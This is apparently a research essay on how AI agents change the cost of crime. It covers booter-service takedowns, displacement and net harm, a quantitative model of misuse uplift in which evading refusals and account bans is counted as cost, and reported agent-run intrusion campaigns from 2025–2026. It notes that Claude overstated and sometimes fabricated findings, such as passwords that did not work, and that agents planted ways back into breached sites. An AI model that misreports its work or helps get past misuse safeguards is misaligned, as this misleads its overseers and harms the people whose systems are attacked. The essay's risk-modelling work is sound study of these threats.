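A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters carry out these attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. The customer chooses a victim and needs almost no technical skill. Because a booter carries out the offence for the customer, it resembles an AI agent more closely than a car or a motorcycle does.

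Police have repeatedly shut down booters, in effect taking away the labour these services did for their customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attack counts with the counts expected from the season and the existing trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
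|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Customers moved to services that were still running. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. This took time, partly because a sudden influx of customers could overwhelm a small service. Collier and colleagues also think that closing the forum's market had a relatively lasting effect because it made working booters harder to find.

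The 2022 operation took down 48 booters, half of those then running. Of these, 25 came back, typically within a day, but their new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks nevertheless recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters had taken over the business or that customers had found other services or methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so many customers evidently knew of alternatives. The time of year may partly explain even the temporary fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

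Difficulty paying stopped more customers of one booter, vDOS. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor, but having to learn an unfamiliar payment method seems to have put off many people who had been willing to pay for attacks.

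### Why some offenders move and others stop

Blocked offenders are more likely to look for an alternative if they have a strong motive. After street closures and intensive policing disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade. Researchers learned that these women had not been committed to prostitution and had chosen it as an easy way to make money. Terrorist groups, by contrast, had political aims that metal detectors did not change.

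Whether blocked offenders move seems to depend on how easily they can find a substitute, as well as on their motive. Jersey City's dealers needed money but mostly stayed where they were, because other dealers already controlled the nearby corners. Booter customers, whom police believe to be largely minors, often switched to another booter, which was almost a perfect substitute, even though many only wanted to win an online game.

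The alternative also has to provide what the offender wanted. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that hijackings and other hostage-takings can both bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. A kidnapping would not help a hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba. Displacement should therefore be greater among hijackers who wanted publicity than among those who wanted transport, though the totals can't confirm this.

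Offenders also have to learn how to carry out the alternative. They tend to choose targets and methods close to those they already know, and even a highly motivated offender needs time to learn a new skill, during which there is less crime. Moving from one booter to another required almost no learning, and an organisation able to hijack an aircraft probably already had much of what it needed for a kidnapping.

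AI agents could greatly reduce the effort of learning a new crime. Someone who knows only one kind of fraud could have an agent carry out another, or could take the same request to a different AI model. The low displacement found in the reviews is based largely on offenders who had to learn any new crime themselves, so it may not predict well what offenders with capable agents would do. But agents can't easily give a dealer the right to work on someone else's corner, and they don't make an unrelated crime satisfy the same wish.

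### Gross and net harm

When a crime becomes easier to commit, some of the people who take it up would otherwise have committed a different crime. The net increase in harm is the added harm from the crime that became easier, minus the harm the replaced crimes would have caused.

Suppose an agent makes one kind of fraud much easier and 100 additional frauds follow. Some of the fraudsters give up thefts to commit them, so 40 thefts no longer happen, and each theft would have done half as much harm as one of the frauds. Counting the harm from one fraud as 1, the net increase is:

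100 − (40 × 0.5) = 80

Fraud statistics alone would show an increase of 100 and so overstate the net harm by a quarter.

The result depends heavily on how serious the abandoned crimes were. If each theft had done as much harm as a fraud, the net increase would be 60. If the fraudsters had instead given up 40 violent robberies, each 2.5 times as harmful as a fraud, there would be no net increase. Criminologists call displacement benign when offenders move to less harmful crime and malign when they move to more harmful crime. The shift from hijackings to kidnappings was probably malign in at least one respect, because kidnappings caused more casualties in the 1970s, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler.

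Putting different crimes on one scale requires a judgement about severity. Economists have estimated what various crimes cost society, including the cost of stolen property and emotional harm, and an analyst can use these estimates as weights. They are imperfect, especially for emotional harm, but an unweighted count gives a pickpocketing the same weight as a kidnapping.

Subtracting all the crimes that offenders gave up when they switched can understate the net increase in crime. If a drug dealer turns to fraud, another dealer may take over the customers, leaving the amount of drug dealing unchanged. This perpetrator displacement is most likely where demand for an illegal product is steady. In the example, if other thieves committed half of the 40 abandoned thefts, the net increase would be 90 instead of 80.

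A burglar who takes up fraud without an agent has less time left for burglary. If an agent does nearly all the work, the burglar can commit fraud and keep burgling, so a drop in burglary offsets little of the added fraud. But a burglar who earns enough from fraud may choose to stop burgling. The displacement studies can't show which response is more common, because they mostly follow offenders after a crime has become harder.

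The correction will also be small if most of the new offenders had committed no crime before. The surge in Hyundai and Kia thefts suggests that this can happen, since city totals did not show thieves simply switching from other makes. Anyone estimating the uplift from agents therefore needs to find out what the new offenders were doing before, and whether they stopped.

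## Calculating misuse risk from the cost of an attempt

To estimate how much harm a new system will add, an AI developer needs more than evidence that people respond to effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this from the time an attempt takes. The method is meant to help developers judge whether safeguards such as refusals and account bans deter enough people to make an AI assistant safe to release. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts that time into expected harm. With this method, a developer could set a threshold for release in advance, as the British AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains.

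### The uplift model

The model defines risk as the expected damage in a year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *t* is the number of hours a person spends on an attempt. The curve *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of hours people will spend. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts by weighting the chance at each number of hours by the share of people who spend that many. Specialists in the type of harm estimate these inputs, partly from tests of what the AI can do.

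As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt a crime that causes $1 million of damage when it succeeds. Eighty of them give up after 100 hours, and twenty persist for 400. Without AI, each person in the first group has a 0.1% chance of success and each person in the second has a 2% chance, so the expected number of successes a year is (80 × 0.001) + (20 × 0.02) = 0.48. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

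| | Success after 100 hours | Success after 400 hours | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 2% | $480,000 |
| AI without safeguards | 1% | 10% | $2,800,000 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.2% | 4% | $960,000 |

Subtracting the risk without AI gives an uplift of $2.32 million without safeguards and $480,000 with them. As printed, the paper's equation for the risk without AI mistakenly uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant instead of the curve without AI. Following it literally would give an uplift of −$1.84 million for the protected assistant, which would mean that releasing it reduced the risk.

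The last row assumes that getting past the safeguards takes half of a person's time. Someone who invests 400 hours then does only 200 hours of useful work, and has the 4% chance of success that 200 hours with an unprotected assistant would give. Clymer and colleagues write the general rule as follows, with *p*₁ for the unprotected assistant and *p*₂ for the protected one:

*p*₂( *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) ) = *p*₁( *r*/*Q* )

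In this equation, *r* is the number of harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled, *Q* is the number a person makes per hour when nothing blocks them, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* requests fulfilled. Evading safeguards delays a person's arrival at the same stage of the work by *E*(*r*) hours. This shifts the success curve to the right, so fewer people persist long enough to reach its higher part. To estimate *E*(*r*), a developer can pay testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, measure how long they take, and add time for each account ban they would have received.

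The rule underestimates the risk when safeguards are very strong. If evading them took 90% of a person's time, 400 hours would yield only 40 hours of useful work and a chance of success below 0.2%, compared with 2% without AI. The model assumes that people keep making the same requests however long each one takes. A real offender would give up on the assistant and work without it, so an analyst should use the higher of the two chances.

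### Assumptions that agent execution breaks

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They had in mind an assistant that answers requests, and four of the assumptions fail when an agent carries out the work.

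The model uses the same number of attempts per year, *a*, to calculate the risk with and without AI, so it counts people who get further because of AI but not people who try only because of it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) leave out the same people when they define uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm. Choosing a high value for *a* only partly corrects this. If the protected assistant in the example doubled the number of attempts to 200, the true uplift would be $1.92 million − $0.48 million = $1.44 million. Using 100 attempts in both terms gives $480,000, and using 200 in both gives $960,000, because that also doubles the risk without AI.

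In this model, an attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and the model assumes that nobody succeeds in less time. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If an agent reduced the person's own work to a weekend, a successful attack would not count as an attempt.

The two-week minimum also affects how long a developer has to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a technique that defeated all the safeguards at once. In their example, risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold because offenders still had weeks of work to do. Clymer and colleagues therefore considered one month soon enough for a developer to fix the problem. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if people could cause large-scale harm in a few days. Agents that do the work quickly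 would bring the time needed closer to that.

A third assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. An agent might also reduce the money needed, change the chance of getting caught, or let an offender reach more valuable targets. The last of these would raise *D*, which the model holds constant.

Finally, the model assumes that a person makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. That is reasonable for someone who has to act on each answer before asking the next question. An agent acts on the answers itself and can make thousands of requests a day. *Q* then becomes very large and *r*/*Q* shrinks towards zero, so nearly all the time a person still spends goes on evading safeguards. If one evasion technique works for thousands of requests, even that time may be short. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety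 Thresholds*, warn that once agents operate at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm doesn't depend on this, because it is the sum of the expected harm from each attempt, even if successes are correlated. But if thousands of offenders rely on the same agent, a single update could stop all of them, or a single flaw could help them all, so harm would vary more from year to year.

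### From hours to a broader cost

If agents do most of the work, hours are no longer a good measure of what an attempt costs a person. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) uses the term "attack compression" for any reduction in an attacker's time, skill, cost or coordination effort. A simple way to combine several such costs is:

*C* = *vH* + *M* + *wT* + *qL*

*H* is the number of hours the person spends on the attempt, and *v* is what an hour is worth to them. *M* is the money they spend. *T* is the number of days the attempt takes, and *w* is how bad each day of waiting is for them, for instance because they worry or lose interest. *q* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is how bad that would be for them. The following figures are invented.

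| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own work, at $20 an hour | 200 hours: $4,000 | 20 hours: $400 |
| Money | $500 | $800 |
| Waiting, at $5 a day | 100 days: $500 | 10 days: $50 |
| Risk of a $20,000 loss if caught | 5%: $1,000 | 10%: $2,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $3,250 |

The agent cuts the person's work by 90% but the total cost by only 46%, because it costs money to run and the provider's records double the risk of getting caught. Someone who looked only at hours would greatly overestimate how much easier the crime had become. In other cases they could underestimate it, because an agent that replaced an accomplice could reduce the risk of betrayal as well as the work.

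*C* also differs between people. A teenager may have plenty of free hours and no money, while a professional criminal may have money but a lot to lose. Some requirements don't fit into a sum. For example, if a crime needs access to a particular building, *C* is unlimited for a person who cannot get in.

In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a paper on mobile network security, an attacker similarly takes part only if the expected return, net of the effort of attacking, exceeds the fixed cost of developing the attack plus the expected cost of being identified. Reducing the effort therefore brings in only attackers whose expected net return then exceeds the other two costs.

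In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss research by Rodriguez and colleagues that treats a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measures how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of completing each step, which they think may apply to more kinds of harm. Those probabilities are enough to model people who are already making an attempt. To predict who will start one, an analyst also needs to know how much effort it requires, because people may decline to do something they would probably succeed at if it takes too much work.

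### An illustrative entry calculation

We can estimate how many people will attempt misuse by comparing what an attempt requires with what people are willing to put in. For simplicity, the example below counts only hours, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose 1,000 people have a motive to commit a certain crime, and the median person is willing to spend 10 hours on it. The hours people are willing to spend follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the hours follows a bell curve, so as many people would spend more than 100 hours as would spend less than one. The crime takes 200 hours, and people begin only if they are willing to spend that long. An agent then reduces the work a person must do to 20 hours.

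The result depends on how much people's willingness varies. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm of hours, about two-thirds of people would spend between 3 and 32 hours. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the same share would spend between 1 and 100 hours. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would begin an attempt, for several values of the hours it takes.

| Hours required | Entrants, narrow spread (0.5) | Entrants, wide spread (1.0) |
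|---|---|---|
| 200 (no agent) | 5 | 97 |
| 100 | 23 (5-fold) | 159 (1.6-fold) |
| 20 | 274 (59-fold) | 382 (4-fold) |
| 2 | 919 (198-fold) | 758 (8-fold) |

When the agent cuts the work to 20 hours, the number of people who begin rises 59-fold if the spread is narrow and 4-fold if it is wide, even though the agent saves the same amount of work in both cases. These multiples come from unrounded figures. For example, with the narrow spread, 4.6 people would begin without an agent.

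If people vary little in how many hours they would spend on an attempt, almost nobody will spend 200 hours, but many would spend 20 or 30. Lowering the requirement to 20 hours therefore lets many more people make an attempt. If people vary widely, nearly a tenth were already willing to spend 200 hours, so the number making an attempt can't grow by as large a factor.

In this example, uncertainty about the spread matters more than how much work the agent saves. Halving the work multiplies entry by 5 if the spread is narrow, but cutting the work tenfold multiplies entry by only 4 if the spread is wide. Researchers can measure the work saved by timing people with and without an agent, but it is much harder to measure how long people would work on a crime they have never tried.

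The number of additional offenders, however, is similar in both cases, at 269 with the narrow spread and 285 with the wide one. If analysts knew how many people had a motive, the spread would matter much less here, but usually they can only estimate how many people already offend. If there are 100 current offenders, the narrow spread implies about 21,600 people with a motive and 5,900 offenders after the agent arrives, while the wide spread implies about 1,000 people with a motive and 395 offenders. Even a rough estimate of how many people have a motive would help analysts choose between the two spreads.

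The increase also depends on the median. If the median were 100 hours instead of 10, the narrow spread would give 274 entrants before the agent and 919 after it, only a 3.4-fold increase. The number of entrants grows by the largest factor when a crime currently takes far more hours than almost anyone is willing to give.

Using the broader cost also shrinks the effect. Suppose the median person would accept a cost of $300, one-twentieth of the original $6,000, just as 10 hours is one-twentieth of 200. When the cost falls to $3,250, entrants rise from 5 to 19 with the narrow spread and from 97 to 150 with the wide one. With the narrow spread, the 59-fold increase becomes about 4-fold because the offender still has to spend money and risk getting caught.

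### What is known about the spread

There is little direct evidence of how much time people will put into a serious crime. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined police files on 63 shootings in the United States. In the 34 cases where the planning time was known, 77% of the attackers had planned for a week or longer. Where the time spent obtaining weapons and equipment was known, 46% had taken at least a week. Four attackers had done all their planning and preparation in less than 24 hours.

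These figures vary widely even within one kind of crime, and they suggest that a two-week minimum would exclude some serious attacks. But they don't give the spread that the calculation needs. They count calendar days rather than hours of work, and 35% of the attackers already owned a gun that they had apparently not acquired for the attack. The researchers also left out apparently spontaneous shootings. Above all, the study covers only people who went through with an attack, so it doesn't show how many others gave up because preparing took too long, or how much longer the attackers would have been willing to prepare.

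A lognormal curve may also be the wrong shape. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes attackers who seek profit and spread their efforts across poorly defended targets from state attackers who are nearly indifferent to cost. A population with both groups could have many people willing to spend only a few hours and a small number willing to spend several thousand. An agent that saved 180 hours might attract many of the first group or hardly any, depending on how many hours most of them would spend. It would barely change how many of the second group made an attempt.

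### The full risk product

For any group of offenders, expected harm is the number of people multiplied by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits risk into these four factors, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) includes this approach among the field's current proposals.

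It is safer to do the multiplication separately for existing offenders and newcomers. Suppose that without an agent, each existing offender makes two attempts a year with a 10% chance of success and causes $10,000 of damage per success, for an expected $2,000 a year. With an agent, the same offender makes ten attempts a year with a 15% chance of success, for an expected $15,000. Newcomers, who have less experience, each make four attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $5,000 of damage per success, for an expected $1,000.

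Some newcomers switch from other crimes. If 40% do, and each of them gives up crimes that would have caused $500 of damage a year, that subtracts an average of $200 a year per newcomer. The table applies these invented figures to the entry example in which the work falls from 200 hours to 20.

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Existing offenders | 5 | 97 |
| Newcomers | 269 | 285 |
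| Damage without the agent | $10,000 | $194,000 |
| Damage by existing offenders with the agent | $75,000 | $1,455,000 |
| Damage by newcomers | $269,000 | $285,000 |
| Damage from crimes newcomers gave up | $53,800 | $57,000 |
| Net increase | $280,200 | $1,489,000 |

After the agent arrives, newcomers cause most of the damage with the narrow spread, whereas with the wide spread most of it comes from existing offenders who attempt more crimes and succeed more often. Discouraging newcomers would therefore help a great deal with the narrow spread and much less with the wide one. Subtracting the abandoned crimes also has a larger effect when newcomers dominate, reducing the increase by 16% with the narrow spread and by 4% with the wide one.

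Treating newcomers as experienced would greatly exaggerate the risk. With the narrow spread, 274 offenders causing $15,000 of damage each would raise total damage 411-fold. The separate calculation gives a 34-fold rise before subtracting the abandoned crimes. Anterola and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model of cyberattacks. They assume that AI draws low-skilled people towards the most difficult intrusions and that most of these newcomers fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than those of existing attackers. They acknowledge that this and the other figures in their model are assumptions.

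The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step in the crime script. Anterola and colleagues point out an exception for steps that an offender can complete in more than one way. The chance of completing such a step is one minus the chance that every way fails. If two independent ways have a 20% and a 30% chance of working, the chance of completing the step is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%. An agent can therefore weaken a barrier by opening a second way past it, even if the agent doesn't help with the usual way.

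Defenders also use AI, which may reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive AI out of their main estimate, which puts the added harm from public access to a highly capable model at $67.9 billion a year. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simplest attacks, their estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. Neither number is a forecast, but the difference shows how much a calculation that covers only offenders can overstate the harm.

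Agents could increase the number of attacks while reducing the average damage from each. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that developing an attack on a piece of software has fixed costs, so attackers have concentrated on widely used programs, where the return is larger. Agents lower those costs and make obscure programs worth attacking. An analyst who kept using the old average damage per attack would overestimate the harm, unless the obscure programs gave attackers a way into larger systems.

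Murray and colleagues applied the four factors to nine types of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI models of October 2025 raised the risk from seven of them. No single factor accounted for most of the change overall, and the number of attempts per offender was never the largest contributor. However, human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one type, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model to simulate several experts.

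The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of offenders and the damage, than about the probability of completing each step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of offenders has no such limit. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The number of offenders is therefore among the least certain factors in the risk calculation, and because the factors are multiplied together, an error in it changes the total by the same proportion.

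The average damage per attack can also be misleading. Murray and colleagues expect a few catastrophes to contribute a large share of the expected harm (a fat tail). They suggest modelling these catastrophes separately, and note that decision-makers may find the probability of exceeding a certain loss more useful than an average.

Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for crimes that nobody commits yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium plant. They assume there are no such offenders without AI, and any multiple of zero is zero. For these crimes, an analyst has to estimate the number of new offenders directly, from how many people have a motive and how much they would be willing to spend.

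## Cyber intrusion: how much human work agents have replaced

Someone who breaks into computer systems has to choose a target, find a weakness, get in, work out what is valuable, take it, and sell it or use it for extortion or spying. Software has long automated single steps, such as checking thousands of websites for a known weakness, but a person had to read the results, decide what to try next and do it. Since 2025 agents have taken over much of that work. Most of the evidence comes from AI developers and security companies, which choose the cases they publish and rarely know how much labour a similar intrusion took before.

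### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), agents did 80–90% of the tactical work and people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and built the system that divided the work among agents. After that, they mostly gave the agents approval to move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, to use stolen passwords elsewhere in a network, and to take particular data.

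In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took two to six hours of the agents' time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

If agents did 80% of the work and reduced human work by the same amount, the group could have attacked five times as many targets with the same staff (1 ÷ 0.2). At 90%, it could have attacked ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller because someone had to check the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. If checking added work equal to 5% of the original workload, the tenfold gain would fall to less than sevenfold (1 ÷ 0.15).

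Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It had no figure for how many hours such a campaign would have taken without AI. The group breached only a handful of the 30 organisations with agents, and Anthropic had no figure for how many the group would have breached by hand.

### Small teams and lone operators

A year later, Anthropic found criminals and political activists working the same way. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

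| Operators | Reported scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking activist working alone | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Set the agents' tasks and left them to work with little supervision |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company | Set general goals and demanded payment |
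| Russian-speaking criminals who had earlier attacked hotel-booking sites | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Set the scope of the work for each target |
| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Developed the system and took part in some break-ins |
| Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions |

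People generally still made the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, what to do with the results and how to profit from them. Agents are starting to do some of this too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a single hacker who used agents for most of the work of stealing a victim's data and holding it to ransom, including the negotiation.

Anthropic's investigators believe that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. That is plausible for the activist, who built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen personal records alone, in a month-long campaign that used model access stolen from other customers. But Anthropic had no comparison group for this judgement. It set out to estimate uplift but could observe only what happened with AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so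 some of its thefts would probably have happened anyway.

Nor did the most automated campaigns do the most damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Anthropic calls these cases the most notable and novel it had found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Averaging them would therefore exaggerate what most offenders do with agents. But the cases may understate what agents can do, because the intruders did not use any of Anthropic's most capable models.

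### Intrusions with no human in the loop

Google's threat analysts changed their assessment quickly during 2026. In April, they had not yet widely observed mass attacks carried out entirely by agents, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). In May, Google (2026) described a shift from early trials to industrial-scale use. By September, Google's analysts were citing criminals who had completed a mass break-in campaign in six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

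On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what Google's analysts believe are the first intrusions to run from beginning to end without a person, and said that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that found flaws in widely used software, worked out how to exploit them and broke in, without anyone approving any step. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

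Compared with the 2025 espionage campaign, this saves only a few minutes of human work per intrusion, but those minutes could still limit the size of a campaign. A person who spends ten minutes on each approval can approve 48 intrusions in an eight-hour day. Without approvals, the number depends on computing power and how many vulnerable targets are available, and attacks can continue while the attacker sleeps.

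People no longer did any of the work of breaking in, but the rest of the crime still required them. Somebody had built the system and arranged its access to AI models, and somebody would have to turn the stolen data into money or intelligence.

Whether these were the first such intrusions depends on which steps count. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) had already reported in May an attack lasting less than an hour that researchers at Sysdig, a security company, considered entirely AI-driven. The researchers discovered the attack only after the intruder had got in, so their account is weaker evidence about how it began.

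### The $50 break-in

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that a hacker had used agents to break into more than 100 companies for about $50 each. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) traces the story to a Reuters investigation of 19 October, which relied on Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Fagerland published the underlying research the same day in *Inside Cairn* (2026). He had found that users of an AI hacking system had left more than 20 of its control panels open to anyone on the internet. The panels showed which targets the users had selected and what the agents had then done, so this evidence comes from the attackers' side and includes their failures.

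Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that one Chinese-speaking criminal ran the $50 campaign and needed to do little once the agents were running. It began on 25 September and mainly targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about a month, the agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, or roughly 8%.

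Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, puts the total cost at about $5,000. That is $50 for each company breached but only about $4 for each site attacked, because about eleven attacks failed for each one that succeeded. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives about $5 per project, which is consistent with the $4 figure if a project is one attempt.

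The $50 covered only breaking into a website, and the hacker had not yet made money from it. The agents left themselves a way back in, apparently so that the hacker could later steal shoppers' card details. A completed theft would cost more, because somebody would have to collect the details and sell or use them, and some of the shops would probably discover the break-in before then. The $50 also excludes the hacker's own time.

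One of the few direct comparisons with human labour comes from Stanford University. Euronews (2025) reported that an agent called ARTEMIS came second out of ten in a test with human hackers and cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. At the professional's rate, $50 buys 50 minutes of work and $4 buys four minutes. Probably no one would hire a professional to break into a small shop on those terms.

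However, criminals did not usually hire professionals for such work. They ran programs that tried the same known weakness on huge numbers of websites, at almost no cost per site. Agents can adapt to each site, which those programs could not, but nobody knows how many of the 100 companies an ordinary program would have broken into. The $50 alone is therefore not enough to calculate how much using agents saves.

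Fagerland could see only people careless enough to leave their panels open. Some of those panels seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, so he had to judge which users were criminals. Even so, his data are a better guide to the success rate than victims' reports. In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed its first five cases of attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The victims had come forward voluntarily. A company is much more likely to notice and report an agent that got in than one that failed, so the true success rate is probably far below 80%.

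### The 832 banned accounts

Case reports can't show how the whole population of AI-using hackers is changing. To study this change, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The three Anthropic researchers selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail to compare the accounts' activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

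Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, combining the threat posed by its user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues added the three components instead of multiplying them so they could flag worrying behaviour even when some information was missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account scores 25 for its user, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Its total of 55 is above the sample's average of 46.8, even though its user has harmed nobody. The scores therefore measure how concerned a defender should be about an account, and they aren't evidence that successful attacks rose by two-thirds.

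Anthropic may also have become better at detecting dangerous users, which Guru and colleagues accept could explain part of the rise. And a moderate increase in scores can move many accounts from low to medium risk. A change in the make-up of a selected sample can't establish Guru and colleagues' conclusion that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing too, though it may be true.

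The accounts' activity changed less than their ratings. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used the model for 16 of them in both halves of the year. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. This technique was the most strongly associated with high risk, and the accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4. In the second half of the year, the researchers saw more people with low or moderate skill asking for help during live attacks.

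The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because its agents carried out successive steps on their own. A risk assessment that only counts the tasks a model can help with would miss this difference.

### Novices and skilled users

Guru and colleagues found that skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. This seems to suggest that agents help beginners almost as much as experts.

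The underground forums where many hackers meet give a different impression. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched more than 100 million posts, made over 15 years, for AI-related terms. They found 97,895 discussions from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 10 December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these in detail, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 others.

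The finding that AI had done little for beginners rests partly on how few people reported success with chatbots sold as unrestricted assistants for criminals. These chatbots attracted great excitement and many requests for free access, but the apparent makers of one admitted that it was just an ordinary model without restrictions. Experienced users mainly got help with routine programming, some of it for their legitimate jobs. One explained that people who don't understand code can't tell which part is broken, or even properly ask the AI to fix it.

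The clearest gains were in high-volume businesses that were already largely automated, such as running fake social media accounts or filling websites with text to earn advertising money. The work in these businesses is mostly logistics, and avoiding detection still took a lot of human effort. Until the end of 2025, there was almost no talk of using agents to manage the servers and services behind more technical crimes.

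The forums also suggest why chatbot advice has produced few new hackers. Newcomers want company, reputation and belonging as much as information, and members complained bitterly when AI-written posts began to fill their discussions. People who learn on the forums make contacts and pick up the group's habits and values, while a chatbot supplies only information. This may matter less to someone who just wants money and has an agent to carry out the attack. But some of the effort that agents remove was never a deterrent to people who enjoy learning to hack and being admired for it.

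The researchers later extended their search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 discussions, and analysed 575 of them. Programming with Claude had become widespread since January. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who had finished software with AI couldn't find a way to make money from it. Agents now appeared in some discussions, mostly for dull administrative jobs.

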